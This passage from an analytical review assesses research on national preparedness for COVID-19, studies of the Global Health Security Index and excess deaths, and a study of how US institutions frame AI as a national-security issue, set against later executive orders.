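Montes and Ulloa Ruiz could have used a much better source. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries after adjusting for factors such as income and population density. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially one another, had fewer infections. In middle-income and rich countries, trust also went with higher vaccination rates. If trust caused the difference in infections, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented about 13% of infections, and doing the same for trust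 between people might have prevented about 40%. However, Montes and Ulloa Ruiz write mostly about institutions, so the larger figure is less relevant to their argument.

### The dispute over the preparedness index

The Collaborators also found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates or death rates among the infected. This agrees with Montes and Ulloa Ruiz, who call predictions based on the index deeply mistaken. However, most later comparisons that use age-adjusted excess deaths suggest that there is a link.

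Recorded cases are a bad measure of how a country performed, because a country that tests more people finds more cases. Recorded deaths have a similar problem, so researchers prefer excess deaths, the number above what they would expect in normal years. They also need to adjust for age, since COVID-19 mainly killed older people and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. The article compares some countries by excess deaths and places Colombia ahead of the United Kingdom and the United States, but it doesn't adjust for Colombia's younger population.

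The timing of the comparison also matters. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared index scores with death rates in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

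Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made the adjustment for age across 183 countries. They calculated this ratio for each one:

*excess deaths ÷ the sum, over all age groups, of (US COVID-19 death rate × the country's population in that group)*

A ratio of 2 means a country had twice as many deaths as it would have had at American death rates. Before the adjustment, the index had a weak positive correlation (0.11) with excess deaths. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39. At a given level of national income, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

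A serious weakness of this result is that it depended on one set of estimates of excess deaths. It disappeared when the team used estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist. Montes and Ulloa Ruiz had used The Economist's figures. Two members of the team, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, had also written the 2021 edition of the index, so they had an interest in showing that the index worked.

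In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson provide further support from a study they published in December 2025. They analyzed islands separately because an island can close its borders effectively even if its health system is weak. The score did not predict excess deaths among islands, but elsewhere higher scores predicted fewer age-adjusted excess deaths, even after they controlled for income and corruption. For a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher predicted about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000.

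In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found the expected link between preparedness scores and excess mortality across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021. When they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. They did not adjust for age, and their sample contained few poor countries. Even so, their result suggests that a high score may partly reflect a country's wealth and good governance.

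By contrast, *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, reports that studies have found no association between preparedness and outcomes, but that economic inequality does predict worse outcomes. The claim about preparedness is too sweeping given the newer results, but the claim about inequality is compatible with them, since Ledesma and colleagues also found lower age-adjusted mortality in more equal countries.

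The index thus seems to have been a better guide than Montes and Ulloa Ruiz acknowledge, at least for countries that are not islands. The United States remains an exception, since it had the highest score but a higher mortality ratio than 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study by Ledesma and colleagues. Latin America is also an awkward example for the article, because it had the highest average ratio in the world, 3.28, and its later success with vaccines came after two exceptionally deadly years.

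The newer studies do support the broader idea that institutions and society matter. The part of the index most strongly linked to lower mortality is the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, inequality and public confidence. It was also the only part linked to lower mortality in all three of Ledesma and colleagues' sets of estimates. Within it, government effectiveness had a stronger association than public confidence in government, and trust in the government's medical advice had no association once the team adjusted for income. People may trust a government because it is competent, and if so, a campaign to improve its image would save few lives.

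### Risks that nobody has lived through

Montes and Ulloa Ruiz accept that methods for handling local disasters may not work at a larger scale, but they believe the lessons still apply because experience of common dangers affects how seriously officials and the public take extreme ones. They propose bringing communities, scientists and decision-makers together and adapting plans as perceptions change. They describe the connection between social perception and global catastrophic risks as an emerging field that needs more empirical research.

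Memory helps most when the next disaster resembles the last one, as COVID-19 resembled SARS. It can also make people plan for too small an event. The article mentions the 2011 tsunami in Japan, which exceeded what the country's defences were designed to withstand. A deliberately caused pandemic might be just as far outside past experience. The authors warn that a person with a few thousand dollars can begin modifying viruses in a home laboratory, and that regulation has not kept up.

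Researchers on biological catastrophes have the same problem with evidence. *No Place to Hide*, a review of how regions might withstand global catastrophic risks, covers studies of resilience to such catastrophes. Most of these studies are about COVID-19, and only a handful consider biological risks more generally.

The German case is better evidence that perception matters for unfamiliar risks. Nobody had lived through a global nuclear war, but fear of one helped turn Germans against nuclear power. People can form strong views about a catastrophe they have no memory of, based on what they know of the state that is supposed to protect them. A government planning for a nuclear winter or a failure of advanced AI would therefore face citizens' existing views of its honesty and competence, even if most of them had never heard of the danger. Montes and Ulloa Ruiz do not say how officials should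 measure these attitudes, or how much weight to give them when they conflict with the scientific evidence.

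## AI framed as a national security issue

Officials and experts also influence how a society judges a danger, for example by calling it a matter of national security. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Colombian journal *Revista de Estudios Sociales* in 2025, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells study how this happened to AI in the United States. They argue that governments should manage AI as a shared risk, mostly through ordinary institutions, because treating it as a contest with an enemy makes international agreement harder.

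### Securitization and ordinary politics

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their account, a speaker presents an issue as an urgent threat to the survival of something valuable, and uses this to justify measures that break the normal rules of politics. They call the valuable thing the "referent object", which is usually a state but can also be a smaller group or all of humanity.

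In 2024, for example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to start a programme like the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The commission was the speaker, the United States was the referent object, and Congress was the audience. Such an attempt is only a "securitizing move" until the audience accepts it, and a persuasive speaker can win acceptance even if the danger isn't real.

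Politicization, in this theory, means treating an issue as normal government business, which officials can regulate, fund and weigh against other priorities. As an example, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give a September 2024 statement on AI and sustainable development by Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state. They found that Blinken named no enemy, used no military language and described nothing as needing protection.

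Later scholars added a category between the two, in which speakers treat an issue as a security matter but focus on conditions that could cause future harm. The article adapts this comparison from work by Mark Rhinard and colleagues. The AI examples in the last row are illustrations.

| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | A direct danger to something's survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | A matter that government can measure and adjust |
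| Aim of policy | Defence against the threat | Better governance and more resilience | The most benefit, after trade-offs with other goods |
| What it justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |
| AI example | A crash programme to beat China to advanced AI | Safeguards on models that could help someone make a biological weapon | Funding for AI in development projects |

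### How the study worked

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language shapes society and the use of power. They examined 25 public statements as speech acts, considering their political function as well as their content.

They chose three groups of speakers: US government bodies, US-based scientific and technical organisations, and the press. A statement qualified if it came through a recognised channel, such as an official report, and its author had the authority or influence to shape public debate. They searched the websites of executive departments, including State and Homeland Security, for documents that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risk or emerging threats. They kept texts that contradicted one another, to avoid selecting only those that suited a hypothesis. For the press, they picked CNN and The New York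 Times because of their reach and regular coverage of the subject.

Next they used the text-analysis program Atlas.ti to label passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took some codes from the theory and added the rest after a first round of analysis. They counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together, then went back to the passages behind the most significant pairings and interpreted them in their political context.

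The authors don't state what period the corpus covers, though the statements they cite date from 2019 to 2024, and they don't list all 25 texts. Their references include no article from CNN or The New York Times, and the commentary they cite comes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Science Media Centre, a British organisation. Readers therefore can't check the press part of the study. The authors also don't report whether a second person coded the same texts independently, a common way to test whether such labels are reliable.

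### Two kinds of security language in government

The authors applied the code "security" most often, at 1,367 times, followed by "risk" at 1,135. They applied "threat" 383 times. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, or in about 6% of the references to risk, and with "threat" 7 times, or in about 2% of the references to threats. The difference is large even allowing for how much more common "risk" is.

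The pattern is much weaker for "militarization", which came up in about 2% of references to risk and 3% of references to threats. It was more closely tied to "adversary", which appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. The counts therefore support a divide between texts about rivals and texts about rules better than one between the words "threat" and "risk".

Two official documents illustrate the contrast. The first is President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. "Risk" made up 42% of its codings, "regulation" 20% and "militarization" under 2%. The paper classifies it as risk-based because Biden wanted to prevent future harm through regulation, but also gave AI special treatment and linked it to national security.

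The second is a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was set up to advise the president and Congress. "Militarization" made up about 11% of its codings and "regulation" 3%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. The paper calls this threat-based securitization and attributes the difference to the institutions' mandates, since a national security commission exists to look for threats.

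They also consider a political explanation, since most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, partly because a 2020 order by Trump on AI in federal agencies leaned towards risk. The two explanations are hard to separate because the commission and the Biden White House had different mandates and worked in different periods. A better test would compare a defence body and a civilian department under the same president.

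A third document shows a limit of counting codes. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of the codings in a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which provides research to Congress. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read this as an even stronger focus on threats. But anyone describing military uses of AI for lawmakers has to write about the military, whatever they think of those uses.

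### Experts and the protection of humanity

Most of the scientific and technical statements presented humanity as a whole as what needed protecting, which Buzan and Wæver call "macrosecuritization". The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, produced three of these statements, in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The participants warned of catastrophic risks and called for technical research and international governance. The paper classes the statements as risk-based because the scientists wanted governments to add AI to their normal agendas.

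They class a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety as threat-based. Its signatories called, in a single sentence, for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, as with pandemics and nuclear war. They base the classification on the mention of extinction, the urgency and the comparison with nuclear war. But the statement fits the risk-based category at least as well, because it names no enemy and proposes no exceptional measure, and pandemics are a standard subject of ordinary public health policy. Classifying a text this short depends heavily on the reader's judgement.

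Some texts in this group focused on the nation instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, argued in a 2024 essay that the United States had to protect the "free world" from rivals such as China. The authors acknowledge that his business interests may have influenced the essay. They also include Project 2025, although it is a conservative political programme and a poor example of scientific opinion.

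### What drives each approach and what follows from it

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute threat-based securitization to geopolitical competition and to military institutions that put national security before global concerns. Administrative agencies work against it, because they tend to turn unusual dangers into routine work and already have regulations they can extend. Scientists encourage macrosecuritization by using their expertise to involve governments and international organisations in a global problem. They also compete with politicians for the authority to define the danger, which depends partly on public trust in experts.

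Once the public sees AI as a security issue, it can come to accept measures that had looked extreme. The paper cites predictions of export controls and of policies as drastic as those of the early nuclear age. It also notes the growing role of the Department of Homeland Security, including its offices for cybersecurity and for weapons of mass destruction. The most extreme possibility, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed, is a government that watches its whole population to stop anyone from building a destructive technology. Wæver warned in 1993 that states may use securitization to expand their own power without good reason.

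Many proposals do not need this kind of justification. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and the authors compare this requirement with normal rules for medicines and aircraft. But they think a system in which a government registers, monitors and controls every AI above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

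The comparison with medicines and aircraft is weaker than it looks, because the paper's main example of ordinary regulation depended on a security power. The Biden administration based its reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

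### National security against global security

The paper draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied earlier attempts to securitize dangers to humanity and concluded that they failed mainly because the great powers put their own power and security first. Buzan and Wæver suggest this may be because a nation can strengthen its sense of identity by defining itself against a rival, while humanity has no outsider to unite against.

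This pattern could repeat with AI. If a government expects AI to decide the balance of power, it has reason to militarize the technology, spend more on the race and take less care. In the most extreme case the paper describes, a state attacks a rival's data centres to prevent it from completing a transformative system.

But national measures can also protect other countries. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen might make developers limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Both steps would also reduce the danger abroad. The United States might require companies to guard a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that China could not copy them. This would also keep the model from criminals and terrorists.

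In the paper's historical precedent, states first gave up biological weapons for reasons of national security and only later banned them by treaty. The United States followed this order, ending its offensive programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The Soviet Union, however, signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme. The precedent supports the idea that one country's self-interested decision can help make an agreement possible, but it also shows that a rival may not comply with an agreement that lacks inspections.

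### The case for managing AI as a risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer a risk-based approach with international cooperation. Their argument has five premises:

1. The most serious dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, new biological weapons and loss of control over advanced systems, affect every country.
2. No world authority can act for humanity, so protection depends on agreement between the major powers.
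3. Governments that concentrate on defeating a rival have reasons to hurry and to refuse joint limits, and a constant sense of crisis helps them bypass normal decision-making.
4. Governments that concentrate on risk can take the same dangers seriously without an enemy or a permanent emergency, which makes agreement easier.
5. Normal institutions can carry out many of the necessary measures.

They conclude that governments should move from threat-based to risk-based policy and, in the long run, treat AI as part of ordinary politics. ORCG had similarly proposed that Latin American countries include AI in their disaster planning.

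The fourth premise has the least evidence. The corpus consists of public statements from or about one country, and the authors do not examine any negotiation in which a change of language led to an agreement. They also say their approach requires trust between countries and transparent, standard methods of managing risk. Rivals usually lack that trust, so they may have to build it before they can change their approach. The authors admit that constant talk of risk can also make insecurity seem permanent and lead people to police their own behaviour.

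### Objections

One objection is that some of the danger comes from hostile people, such as a foreign intelligence service that steals a model or a group that uses one to attack a power grid. A policy that only managed "conditions that could lead to harm" might neglect counterintelligence and deterrence. The authors partly answer this with their examples of DNA screening and model weights, and they call for a balance with national security. This makes their position more reasonable but less distinctive. They give officials no rule for deciding when a hostile actor is dangerous enough to justify a threat-based response.

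Security language can also speed up safety measures that governments have neglected. The authors largely accept this, saying that national securitization can produce fast and effective action and that a state can usually mobilise its own agencies more easily than it can start a multilateral initiative. They worry about what happens later, when officials have exceptional powers and a rival to blame. How serious that danger is depends on details such as when the powers expire and whether courts can review them, which the authors do not discuss.

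A more basic gap in the evidence is that the study covers only speakers, while securitization in the original theory also depends on an audience. The study can show that some American institutions tried to make AI a security issue, but not whether they persuaded Congress or the public, or whether their language caused any policy. The authors acknowledge that their choice of media may have left out other voices, but they do not address the lack of evidence about the audience.

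Results from one country may not hold elsewhere. Seloom (2025), in *Securitising AI*, finds that the Gulf monarchies combine modernisation with regime survival when they treat AI as a security issue. Seloom calls the result "routine exceptionality", which is hard to place in a scheme that separates exceptional measures from routine government. International bodies also discuss AI in terms of threats. Martini, in *The inescapable future of AI-enabled security*, examines the United Nations' discussion of AI in the hands of terrorists. Moving AI policy to a multilateral body would therefore not guarantee a risk-based approach.

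### US policy after the article

Two later executive orders allow a rough check on the article's expectations. In *Launching the Genesis Mission*, signed on 24 November 2025, Trump described AI as a race for global dominance and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The 2024 commission used similar language, but the programme is different. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data on one platform and use AI to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. Trump named no enemy and worked through existing laws and budgets. He used wartime language for what is mostly a science programme, so such language alone is a poor guide to how exceptional a policy will be.

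The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) mainly addresses AI's ability to help people break into computer systems. Trump made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding, after classified tests, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

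This fits the article's expectation that security agencies would play a larger part in AI policy and do some of that work in secret. The clearinghouse could also become an example of a national measure that helps other countries, since its repairs would benefit foreign users of the same software. But the extraordinary powers the article expected did not come about here. Participation is voluntary, and Trump explicitly ruled out using this part of the order to create compulsory licensing for new models. Biden's more risk-based order had placed a legal duty on developers, but Trump's order, which refers more to adversaries, placed none.

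The June order gives some support to the argument that security concerns can speed up safety measures. Trump had opposed what the order calls "overly burdensome regulation", and *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats early government access to new models as a major change. But the change had limits. When the White House presented another order and an industry accord on "super intelligence" that September, the vice president still spoke in favor of working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

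The article's example of model weights also came close to actual policy. In another directive from June 2026, Trump told national security agencies to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). It is too early to tell whether this will also keep dangerous models from criminals, as the authors hoped.

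*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), from the RAND research institute, suggests that governments may not have to choose between competition and risk management. It argues that a country's gains from AI depend on what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption. A government that wants to beat its rivals therefore has a selfish reason to invest in safety and resilience. This could persuade officials who have no interest in a global agreement, though it gives them no reason to slow AI development jointly with other countries.

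### Ulloa's essays on AI

Ulloa's own writing on AI after the change of field also covers resilience. Ulloa mentioned the subject when describing the 2025 posts for Aixo, but did not summarise any particular essay's argument.
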